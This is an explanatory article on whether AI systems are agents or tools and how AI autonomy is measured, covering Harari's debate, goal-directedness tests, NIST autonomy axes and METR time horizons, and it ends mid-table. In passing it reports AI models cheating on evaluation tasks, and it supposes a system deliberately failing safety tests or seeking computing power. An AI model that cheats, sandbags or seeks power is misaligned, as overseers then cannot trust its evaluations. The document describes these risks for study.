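# Whether AI systems compete with humans as agents, and how to sort AI autonomy by application

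## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that do work that people do by thinking, such as recognising faces, translating, driving and writing programs. Writers disagree about two linked questions. The first is whether an AI system can be an agent that competes with people, or is a tool whose effects are attributable to its users. The second is how to classify an AI system's autonomy, which means roughly how much it gets done without help. Every system could be placed on a single general scale, or systems could be divided into categories such as driving, weapons and medicine, and sorted within each by how much of the work people hand over to them.

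Whether AI is an agent or a tool has become a public dispute. Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, said on the American television programme *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", and he has repeated the claim in interviews and lectures. His distinction is about who decides. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he said that people choose what a printing press prints and which cities an atom bomb destroys, whereas an AI starts to make such choices itself. At Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder (transcript in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He was still drawing the same contrast in London on 5 October 2026, when he described a tool as something in our hands that gives us power (The Nerve's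 *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026).

In an Oxford lecture, Harari used coffee machines to explain what makes something an agent, which for him does not require consciousness. The lecture survives in an abridged Chinese text, Sina's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026). An ordinary automatic machine is not an agent, because it follows a fixed program and makes a cup when someone presses the button. But suppose a machine observes a customer for some weeks, predicts that she wants an espresso and makes one before she asks. It has learned something and made a decision. If it then invents a new drink, it has changed in a way its makers did not foresee, which Harari considers the mark of real AI.

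In a reply from the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025) calls Harari's view erroneous but increasingly dominant. Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and a visiting fellow at the institute, distinguishes three ways of describing AI: as a competitor, as a collaborator and as a tool. She classes Harari's view as the first and defends the third, arguing that an agent acts with forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines currently lack.

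The two of them use the word "agent" differently. Harari's learning coffee machine could meet his standard and fail hers without either of them being wrong about the machine itself. Both also move quickly from being an agent to being a competitor, though a thing can be either without being the other. These terms need to be clarified before the dispute can make progress.

### From language model to AI agent

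Most of the systems now in dispute are built on a language model, a computer program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it huge amounts of text and adjust the numbers until the program is good at predicting how a text continues. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Other software selects one token and adds it to the end, and the process repeats with the longer text. Further training shifts the predictions towards continuations that people find useful, such as an answer after a question. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes most current AI systems as still essentially token-prediction machines, though with some ability to generalise to new uses.

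On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text. It can explain how to move a meeting, but it cannot move one. An AI agent, in the industry's sense, is what developers get when they place the model inside a loop and connect it to other software. Take a request to move a meeting of four people to next week:

1. A controlling program gives the model the request, along with a list of the functions it may use, for example one that looks up calendars and one that sends invitations.
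2. The model produces a plan and then, in a fixed format, a call: the name of a function and the details it needs, here the four names and the dates.
3. The controlling program recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues from that longer text. If the calendars rule out Tuesday, it may propose Wednesday and call the function that sends invitations.
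5. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message in place of another call, or when the controlling program reaches a limit on time or cost.

At each step of the loop, the model still only continues a text. But some of its text now has effects, and these come back as new text on which the next step depends. Developers usually add some form of memory so that the system can keep notes over a long job. They also use the word "tool" for a function that the system can call to fetch information from an outside source or send information to it. This sense is unrelated to Harari's or Margaryan's.

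"AI agent" has no widely accepted definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), which compares descriptions from two leading AI companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's description requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. *Lost in Definition*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also finds that industry definitions vary. They differ over planning, memory, perception, learning and whether a language model is necessary, and autonomy is the only requirement they all share.

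### Agent, tool and autonomy

"AI agent" is therefore a product label, and a product sold under it may or may not be an agent in the older, more general sense. An agent in that sense is a system whose behaviour is well explained by goals that it pursues through its actions. A cat that finds one way to its food blocked will try another, and we can predict both routes by supposing that it is after the food. A river reaches the sea, but slope and rock explain its course, and supposing that it has a destination doesn't improve our predictions. Agency in this sense comes in degrees. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner has some agency, while a program that only sorts images of handwritten digits takes no actions and would not normally count as an agent. Researchers have also proposed stricter and more formal tests.

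A tool serves its user's goals and has none of its own. This definition is easy to apply to a hammer, but harder to apply to an AI agent that works for hours towards a goal someone typed in. Chai and Railton note that people still supply most of the end goals of such systems (the passenger names the destination, the engineer names the programming task), and that the system forms only the intermediate goals and plans. One can describe such a system as a tool serving its user's goal, or as an agent that has adopted someone else's goal. Much of the disagreement about AI as a tool is about which description fits better.

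Autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out its work without human intervention. Philosophers use the word for self-government, and some add that a self-governing being must act on the right values. In engineering, according to *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), the word refers to a system running without direct human intervention. Engineering definitions also differ. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose* (2024) defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex surroundings without supervision or correction. It contrasts this with the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, under which an autonomous system can modify its own goal or intended field of use without outside intervention. The standard, interpreted strictly, would exclude a driverless taxi that crosses a city alone but always goes where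 the passenger asked.

Defining autonomy precisely takes two more terms, capability and permission. Capability is what a system can do when people let it try, and permission is what the people responsible allow it to do without asking. A payments program may be able to send a million pounds abroad while the bank lets it send only fifty. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* builds on this difference and treats an AI agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability and its operating environment. At the third level of the scale in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), the software works out a course of action for the whole mission and presents it to human operators for approval. At the fourth, it carries out such a course of action and reports afterwards. The software could plan equally well at both levels.

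### Three kinds of competitor

Agency, autonomy and competition do not always occur together. A thermostat can hold a room at twenty degrees all winter without anyone intervening. It is autonomous in that one small job, but a sensor and a switch explain everything it does, and it competes with no one. A trainee surgeon is plainly an agent, yet she has little autonomy while a senior colleague supervises her.

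A chess program is a formidable opponent. The best way to predict its moves is to assume that it is trying to win, so it has some claim to be an agent, and Harari counts it as one within its narrow field. But it has no stake in winning, and it plays because a person started a game. A hired negotiator is an agent on any definition and competes hard with the people across the table, but she does so to get a better price for her client.

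"Competitor" therefore has at least three meanings, and the argument over AI moves between them:

- A **substitute** does work that people would otherwise be paid to do, as the power loom did the work of weavers.
- An **opponent on someone's behalf** competes with people because its owner or user has set it to, as a trading program does when it bids against human investors for the profit of a fund.
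- A **rival in its own right** competes with people for the sake of a goal that no person gave it or would endorse.

### Missions, domains and how much people hand over

Classifying autonomy requires a few terms. A mission is an assigned undertaking with a goal, a scope and conditions under which the system must complete it, such as delivering supplies to an outpost by a given road before dark. The word is most common in military writing. In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, Goncharuk (2025) reserves "true" autonomy for a machine that carries out an entire mission without human instructions along the way or outside data such as satellite positioning. Goncharuk, who runs a company that develops autonomous drones and robots, includes reconnaissance, deliveries and attacks among such missions. He expects people to keep defining the goals for the next few years, and wants systems within five years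 that determine their own missions.

A domain is a field of use with its own conditions, risks and rules, such as driving or medicine. Conditions also vary within a domain. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the example of a car that completes a journey without its driver both on a clear highway and in a city centre with dense, unpredictable traffic. Such a car has more autonomy than one that manages only in tightly controlled surroundings, even if neither needs help where it works. Vehicle engineers therefore state the place, weather, speed and traffic they designed an automated vehicle for, and call these conditions its operational design domain. Researchers who study AI agents in software often instead measure task length, the time a skilled person takes to do the task. A model's time horizon is the task length it completes at a stated success rate, for instance half the time.

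The application level is how much of an undertaking people hand to the system. With a delivery drone, they might hand over one function, such as holding a steady height while a pilot steers, or a whole task, such as flying from the depot to one address. They might hand over a whole mission, such as making the afternoon's deliveries, which includes detouring around a storm and handling a parcel that nobody is home to receive. At the highest level, the system also chooses its missions, deciding which deliveries to make at all. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, call it a subtle but important misconception to treat a whole system as autonomous because some of its functions are.

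### What hangs on the answers

Responsibility is the most obvious thing at stake. If someone is injured with a knife, a court looks for the person who used it, and on the tool view a court should likewise look for the user, owner or maker of an AI that causes harm. That approach would be harder to apply to an AI that is a rival in its own right, since by definition nobody gave it the goal it was pursuing. At Davos, Harari asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and to sue. He opposes this for now. In Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), an account of his interview with the newspaper *El País*, he observes that an AI cannot hold a bank account because it has no legal identity, and he points to a decision by Argentina's government to authorise companies directed by non-humans.

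The answers also affect what people must supervise, and when. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi has to make split-second decisions to avoid an accident, with no time to consult anyone, so the autonomy that makes it useful also takes away some human control. Its operators can check the vehicle beforehand and study its record afterwards, but they cannot approve each turn of the wheel. People using an AI agent to draft contracts, however, could approve every document. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some people working with AI agents misunderstood when they needed to take over.

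Finally, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that without gradations of autonomy, regulators risk holding very different AI agents to the same standards, creating needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in oversight for others. Requiring a person to confirm every action would make a program that sorts email nearly useless, but it might add little oversight to a system that plans a month of hospital treatment if the person confirming each step never sees the plan.

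## When an AI system counts as an agent

Standards for agency range from having a sensor and a switch to being able to reflect on one's own conduct. A thermostat, a chess program and a coding agent make good test cases because each meets a different set of these standards. The chess program scores the positions its possible moves lead to and plays the move with the best score. The coding agent writes software and can call functions that read files, edit code and run tests. Claude Code and Cursor Agent are commercial examples.

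### Sensing and acting

The best-known textbook definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. It defines an agent as anything one can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, which is broad enough to include all three systems. Russell and Norvig offer the idea as an aid to analysing and designing systems, and do not claim that it divides the world into agents and everything else.

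Stan Franklin and Art Graesser tried to distinguish agents from ordinary programs in a 1996 paper, *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because the payslips it prints do not normally change the data it reads next. A thermostat does, because the heat it switches on changes its next reading, although a person sets its target temperature, so the agenda is only loosely its own. A coding agent fits the definition better, because it edits a file, runs the tests and uses the results to choose its next edit.

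Other engineers distinguish weak from strong agency. In the definitions collected in *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024), a weak autonomous agent controls its own state, reacts to its environment and persists over time, while a strong agent also has goals and initiative. The paper also lists types of agent, from simple reflex agents, which respond immediately to what they perceive, to utility-based agents, which choose by calculating the value of outcomes. The thermostat is a simple reflex agent, and the chess program is close to a utility-based one.

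### Prediction as the standard

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what we gain by describing something as having goals. We can predict a falling stone from physics and an alarm clock from its design. We predict a human opponent better by assuming that she has beliefs and aims and will act sensibly on them. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as the claim that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

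Treating the thermostat as an agent doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, since a one-line description of its wiring works just as well. It does help with the chess program, because nobody could predict the program's next move by following millions of arithmetic operations. It also helps with a coding agent that needs a missing software library. An observer who knows the agent's goal can guess that it will install the library or find a substitute, which would be much harder to predict from the billions of numbers in the language model.

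Judging agency by prediction can also count something as an agent when it isn't one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideally suited to reducing the flow of water, so someone who considers only what a system does might conclude that this is the rock's goal. The paper raises this problem against a formal definition related to Dennett's idea, under which a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by giving it an objective.

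### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Heading right gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and heading left 30%. The probability that the cheese lies to the right then drops to 0.1, and the mouse has enough trials to notice. If it starts heading left, its behaviour depended on the consequences.

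The same procedure works on a thermostat:

1. List the quantities involved: the temperature reading, the position of the switch and the temperature of the room.
2. Separate out the rules that connect them. The thermostat's rule is to switch on below twenty degrees. The heater's rule is to warm the room when it is on.
3. Change the heater's rule by installing a unit that cools the room when it is on, and leave it there for many readings.
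4. Check whether the thermostat's rule has changed. It has not. At nineteen degrees the switch turns the unit on, the room cools to eighteen and the unit stays on. The thermostat alone is not an agent.
5. Widen the boundary to include the people who designed the thermostat, and repeat the test. Had they known that the unit would cool the room, they would probably have wired the switch the other way round. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

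The formal version also identifies the agent's goal, by checking whether a dependence survives when the experimenter cuts off a quantity's further effects. The slipperiness of the ice matters to the mouse only because the mouse's position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter cuts that link, the slipperiness stops mattering, so the cheese is the goal and the position is a means to it.

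Kenton and colleagues see an important insight in step 5, even though it may look like a trick. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. People created the thermostat, so one could equally say that its designers were the agents.

Whether a chess program counts as an agent depends on how it is built. A program that searches ahead will choose different moves as soon as someone changes the rules it searches with, for instance by letting pawns move backwards. A trained network that maps a position directly to a move will keep playing as before until its developers retrain it. Kenton and colleagues say such frozen systems are not, in general, agents, although the training process is one.

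The coding agent is harder to classify. Its language model usually stays fixed while it works, so in one sense it is frozen too, but the model's input changes with every result. Suppose a command that used to run the tests now only deletes temporary files, and its output shows this. A capable coding agent will probably look for another way to run the tests. People pass the causal test because they usually adapt when told that their actions have new effects, and a user can tell a coding agent the same thing. If we judge the agent by what it does over a whole session, it can pass. That seems more useful than judging the fixed model alone, since people also adapt by taking in information.

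### Measuring goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or no. MacDermott and colleagues instead turn Dennett's idea into a score. Choose a possible goal and, for each level of success, write down the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except that goal and a degree of skill. Then take whichever of these models best predicts the system's actual behaviour and compare it with guessing:

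*goal-directedness = average log-probability of the system's actions under the best model − average log-probability under random choice*

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores zero.

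A working thermostat whose goal is a steady room temperature could also reach 0.69 on each choice. In a chess position with thirty legal moves, the maximum is ln 30, about 3.4, because finding the one best move among thirty is stronger evidence of a goal than picking correctly between two. But scores add up over successive decisions, so a thermostat that runs all winter could outscore a chess program that plays one game. The formula measures how much evidence there is of a goal rather than how sophisticated the system is.

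MacDermott and colleagues ran experiments on a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. The goal-directedness score fell towards zero as they made the moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. They tested no language models, and they warn that results depend heavily on which quantities the researcher chooses. Any system with fixed responses can look perfectly goal-directed towards its own output, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. Researchers would score a coding agent on something else, such as whether the finished program works.

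Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did test language models, with a different measure. They asked how much of its ability a model uses on a goal that someone gives it:

*goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)*

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, and the model should reach 18 given how well it can measure. If it builds 17, it scores two-thirds, because it gained 2 of the 3 centimetres that its skill should add over random choices. The score separates effort from competence, so a clumsy model that does its best still scores 1.

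The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic three to five simulated blocks, which the models could measure repeatedly but only with random error. They first tested how accurately each model judged a block's height when that was its only task. From those errors they simulated the tower the model should have been able to build, and compared it with the one it did build. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

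The tests date from March and April 2025. They left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because these models often invented the simulation's replies. The scores are therefore poor evidence about the coding agents of late 2026. The method still applies, and so does the warning that a system may be able to do a job and still not do it when the job is part of a larger task. An observer who predicts such a system's behavior from its goal alone will sometimes be wrong.

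### Profiles instead of a single score

Chai and Railton doubt that anything beyond the most basic agency fits on one scale. At the bottom they put nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches, which merely start one of a fixed set of responses. Above that, they describe an agent by a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees. A sponge larva cannot plan, for example, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. Applying their seven capacities to a thermostat, a coding agent and a chess program like AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, gives roughly these profiles:

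| Capacity | Thermostat | Chess program | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | One temperature | The board and the legal moves | Instructions, files and test results |
| Goal-directedness | A fixed set point | Winning the game | The user's task, with subgoals it forms itself |
| Expectation | None | An estimated value for each position | Predictions about what a change will do |
| Decision-making | One fixed rule | Chooses among moves by estimated value | Chooses the next edit or command |
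| Planning and self-monitoring | None | Looks several moves ahead | Writes plans and checks them against results |
| Learning | None | In training, not usually during a game | Within a session, from errors and feedback |
| Autonomy | Complete, in one small job | Complete, within a game | Depends on what its users permit |

Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Environmental interaction covers how well a system understands its surroundings and how much it affects them. Goal-directed behaviour covers forming, understanding and achieving objectives. Temporal coherence, which Chai and Railton do not list separately, means keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time. A thermostat needs no memory, and a chess program can choose its next move almost entirely from the current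 position. But a coding agent on a long job can lose track of its original task, a problem Lassiter and Bent call agent drift.

### The human standard

The psychologist Albert Bandura described four features of human agency. People form intentions, which include plans for carrying them out. They exercise forethought, letting the outcomes they anticipate guide what they do now. They regulate themselves, holding their conduct to a plan and to their own standards. And they reflect on whether their thinking is sound and their pursuits worthwhile. Critics such as Margaryan deny that AI is an agent because, they argue, it lacks features like these.

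The thermostat has none of these features. The chess program has narrow forethought, but it cannot consider whether to play chess. A coding agent behaves as though it has more of the features, since it can write a plan, predict which tests a change will break, run them and revise. Reflection is harder to judge. Developers can have a language model assess its own answer and then prompt it for a better one, but its standards come from its training and instructions. Chai and Railton think that neural networks could acquire models of themselves and use them to do some of what self-reflection does, while falling well short of full self-consciousness. They also say that today's chatbots lack a unified self.

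Chiappetta and Mahari, whose work Lassiter and Bent report, tried to make part of such a standard observable. They draw on American case law and philosophical writing on intent to score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. For purpose, a system scores 1 if it can restate a goal but is easy to divert from it, and 3 if it keeps the goal despite distractions. For foresight, it scores 2 if it identifies the direct results of its actions. A system could score highly on all five without ever evaluating whether its goal was worth having, so the test leaves out the most demanding part of Bandura's account.

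### Whether agency depends on the observer

All these standards treat agency as a fact about the system. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that it is a status people grant one another, and sometimes machines. They cite a study in which some chatbot users found the chatbot agent-like and others did not. In their view, it makes no sense to say that AI's agency is increasing, because agency is not a quantity inside the machine. They also see a commercial motive for such claims, because a company that persuades the public that its model is an agent may shift blame for harm onto the model.

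In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use mathematics to reach a related conclusion, that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, nobody can tell whether it is searching or wandering. Goals can also be more or less specific, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. For a coding agent, "make the software work" and "make the tests pass" predict the same behaviour unless a test is faulty.

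The observer chooses the boundary of the system and the goal to test for, and the thermostat's status changed when its designers were included in the system. But two people who agree on those choices will see the same result when they swap the heater for a cooler. They can make identical predictions about the room even if they disagree about whether "agent" is the right word. The social account is much more useful for explaining who gets called an agent and who benefits from that than for predicting what a system will do next.

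### Whether behaviour is enough

A system's inner states hardly matter for two kinds of competition. A substitute needs no goals; the power loom, for example, had none. An investor bidding against a trading program doesn't need to know whether anything goes on inside it beyond what determines its bids. Companies already compete in this way. Chai and Railton note that corporations lack a unified psyche but pursue goals of their own, which can't be reduced to their members' goals.

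Goals are harder to infer from behaviour when competitors respond to each other, and the formal tools for inferring them are weakest in these situations. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes that a system's success does not depend on what other agents decide. Methods that drop this assumption need calculations that grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

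An AI system's inner workings matter more when it is a rival in its own right, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that served those goals. Means and ends are also hard to tell apart from outside. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect its final goal only through an intermediate step, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the goal. A coding agent that gathers computing power because its user's task requires it may look just like one whose final goal is computing power.

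In this argument, "inner states" are whatever in the system determines how it would act in untested conditions, and they need not involve consciousness. Researchers can study them by varying the conditions, as the causal test does, or by examining the system's internals. The 2026 study does both. It changes the agent's environment, sets it tasks with several goals, and uses probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard caution that probes face the same difficulty in identifying exactly which goal is present. In one earlier experiment, researchers trained classifiers to distinguish networks that had learned from sparse feedback from those that had learned from frequent feedback, assuming that sparse feedback produces goal-directedness. Such a probe is only as good as its training examples, and nobody has an undisputed example of a language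 model with a goal of its own.

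## Autonomy as the ability to complete a mission without help

One way to judge a system's autonomy is by whether it can finish an assigned job without help. In 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included this idea in a vocabulary for unmanned vehicles and robots. It defined a system as fully autonomous when it is "expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention".

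A robot can be fully autonomous in this sense and still be a tool, because someone else assigns its mission. Goncharuk hopes to see systems that choose their own missions, which the definition does not require.

Four years later, NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) dropped the words "expected to" and added that the system must adapt to changing conditions. For example, a supply robot might plan another route when its road is blocked. NIST also counts stopping and waiting for new instructions as adapting. This is often sensible, but a robot that waits for instructions hasn't finished its mission alone.

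### Three axes instead of one

The phrase "within a defined scope" lets very simple machines qualify. A washing machine completes a wash without anyone's help, but few people would call it highly autonomous. In its 2007 account of the ALFUS framework, NIST uses this example to explain why it doesn't rate systems on human involvement alone. It describes them on three axes:

- **Mission complexity** rises with tight deadlines, precision, coordination with others, adversaries and the amount the system has to know.
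- **Environmental difficulty** rises with rough terrain, bad weather, poor light, radio interference and surroundings that keep changing.
- **Human independence** rises with the share of the mission that the system plans and carries out itself.

The ground robots that carry supplies to Ukraine's front line show that a system can score high on some axes and low on others. According to Goncharuk, nearly 47% of Ukrainian missions with unmanned ground vehicles have involved delivering supplies or evacuating the wounded, and people still drive most of these vehicles remotely. Such a robot would score fairly high on mission complexity, because enemy drones target it and the supplies have to arrive in time. It would score high on environmental difficulty and low on human independence. If its makers replaced the remote driver with software that drove the whole route, only the human independence score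 would change. The washing machine, by contrast, scores high on human independence and very low on the other axes.

NIST calculates each axis score as a weighted average of more detailed measures, such as the percentage of a mission that the onboard computers plan and execute. It says one could average the three scores into a single index, but that the result would probably be over-simplified. The washing machine and the remotely driven robot could have similar averages for opposite reasons. NIST also renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

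Independence from people is hard to measure, and NIST did not settle how to measure it. It defines an intervention narrowly, as an unanticipated action by a person to help complete a task. By that definition, a supervisor who watches a screen for ten hours without acting has not intervened, even though the system may have needed her there. But NIST also suggests counting the time people spend monitoring.

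Newman (2021) rejects scales like this one. In *Coming to Terms*, published in the aviation magazine *Vertiflite*, he argues that "autonomous" is a yes-or-no word, since an actor either performs a task autonomously or has supervision. This may be true of a single task, but a mission contains many tasks, and a robot that needs a driver only to cross a river does more of the mission alone than one that needs a driver throughout.

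### What the system must be independent of

NIST's definition excludes only help from people, whereas Goncharuk's also rules out satellite navigation and data links. A drone that flies a whole mission by GPS without a human operator could therefore be fully autonomous by NIST's definition but not autonomous at all by Goncharuk's.

Goncharuk's reasons are practical. Russian forces jam and falsify GPS signals in Ukraine, and he says anyone can buy a jamming device for a few dozen dollars. A remotely driven evacuation robot that loses its radio link or GPS signal may stop under fire with a wounded soldier aboard. He wants such vehicles to navigate with onboard sensors and preloaded maps, and he wants the Pentagon to define autonomy clearly and buy accordingly. Jamming is a real problem, but his company, A19Lab, develops autonomous systems, so both that policy and the label "true autonomy" would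 favour its products.

The ALFUS framework accounts for GPS on a different axis, environmental complexity. NIST lists positioning aids and markers among the things that make an environment less complex. If the enemy jams GPS, the environment becomes more complex, and a robot that still completes the mission gets credit for that. This seems better than refusing to call the GPS-guided drone autonomous, because it records what the drone can do and under what conditions.

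NIST's 2004 vocabulary was closer to Goncharuk in that it called a system "remotely guided" if it needed continuous input from any outside source, which could include another machine. The 2008 edition treats "remotely guided" as another name for remote control, which it defines as control by a human operator. It also allows an autonomous system to receive its mission from another system. A drone that receives its mission from a computer on the ground can therefore be autonomous under the 2008 edition.

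In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security think tank, doubted that "full autonomy" means anything unless the speaker names the task. He proposed asking whether a machine has enough autonomy to get the job done, which depends on the mission, the surroundings and the available communications. He thought undersea vehicles already had enough, because they meet few obstacles and could carry out missions without direct supervision. Ground vehicles did not yet have enough to find their way through cluttered terrain when communications were down.

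On this view, a system only needs to work without the things that might be missing when it is used, so Goncharuk's requirement makes sense on a jammed front line but is unnecessary in a warehouse. Most coding agents would fail his test, because their language models usually run in a distant data centre and stop responding when the connection drops. That hardly matters in an office with a reliable network.

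### The time horizon

The most widely used measure of how much AI agents can do alone is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a success criterion that a program can check.
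2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
3. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process.
4. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by cheating.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates.

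The curve is a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, METR fits it to the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.) One way to write the curve is:

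*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^b)*

The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the 50% horizon, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the probability of success is one half, whatever the value of *b*.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. At 80% success the agent fails once for every four successes, so (27 ÷ 289)^b must equal one quarter, which gives a *b* of about 0.585. For a one-hour task, 60 ÷ 289 is 0.208, and raising that to the power 0.585 gives 0.40. The probability is 1 ÷ 1.40, or about 71%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

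| Time the task takes a person | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The agent's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 71% for a one-hour task to 43% for an eight-hour task. Shortening the task raises the chance just as slowly, so the agent still fails about one in five half-hour tasks.

METR has since expanded its set of tasks, which raised the 50% estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical error that had affected its results. The 50% horizon is now about 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon about 49 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page that takes the figures from METR's data file. These imply about 77% success on a one-hour task and 41% on an eight-hour one. The 50% horizon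 has hardly moved from the original 289 minutes, but the 80% horizon, which matters more for deciding which jobs to hand over unchecked, has nearly doubled.

### What a time horizon leaves out

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so an agent may consistently succeed on some of them and consistently fail on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks belonged to which group could rely on the agent more than its average success rate suggests.

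The human times come from people new to the problem. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project. Each task also has to be a coherent unit of work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program in which each fix reveals another bug.

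On the ALFUS axes, METR keeps human independence at its maximum, since nobody helps the agent, and keeps the environment simple. Only mission complexity varies, and METR measures it by length alone. The tasks don't require the agent to negotiate with a colleague or work out what a client wants. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The time horizon is probably the closest thing to a measurement of autonomy as NIST defines it, but it covers only tidy missions in a few fields.

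### Where the measurement stands

When Metavert read METR's data file on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May 2026. That update added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In the file, Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours (95% confidence interval: 8.5 to 55.1 hours) and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours.

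The interval is so wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. To find the task length at which a model starts failing half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. With so few long ones, the result depends heavily on a handful of tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape.

Cheating makes the long tasks harder still to interpret. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers, which Metavert reports:

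| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours |
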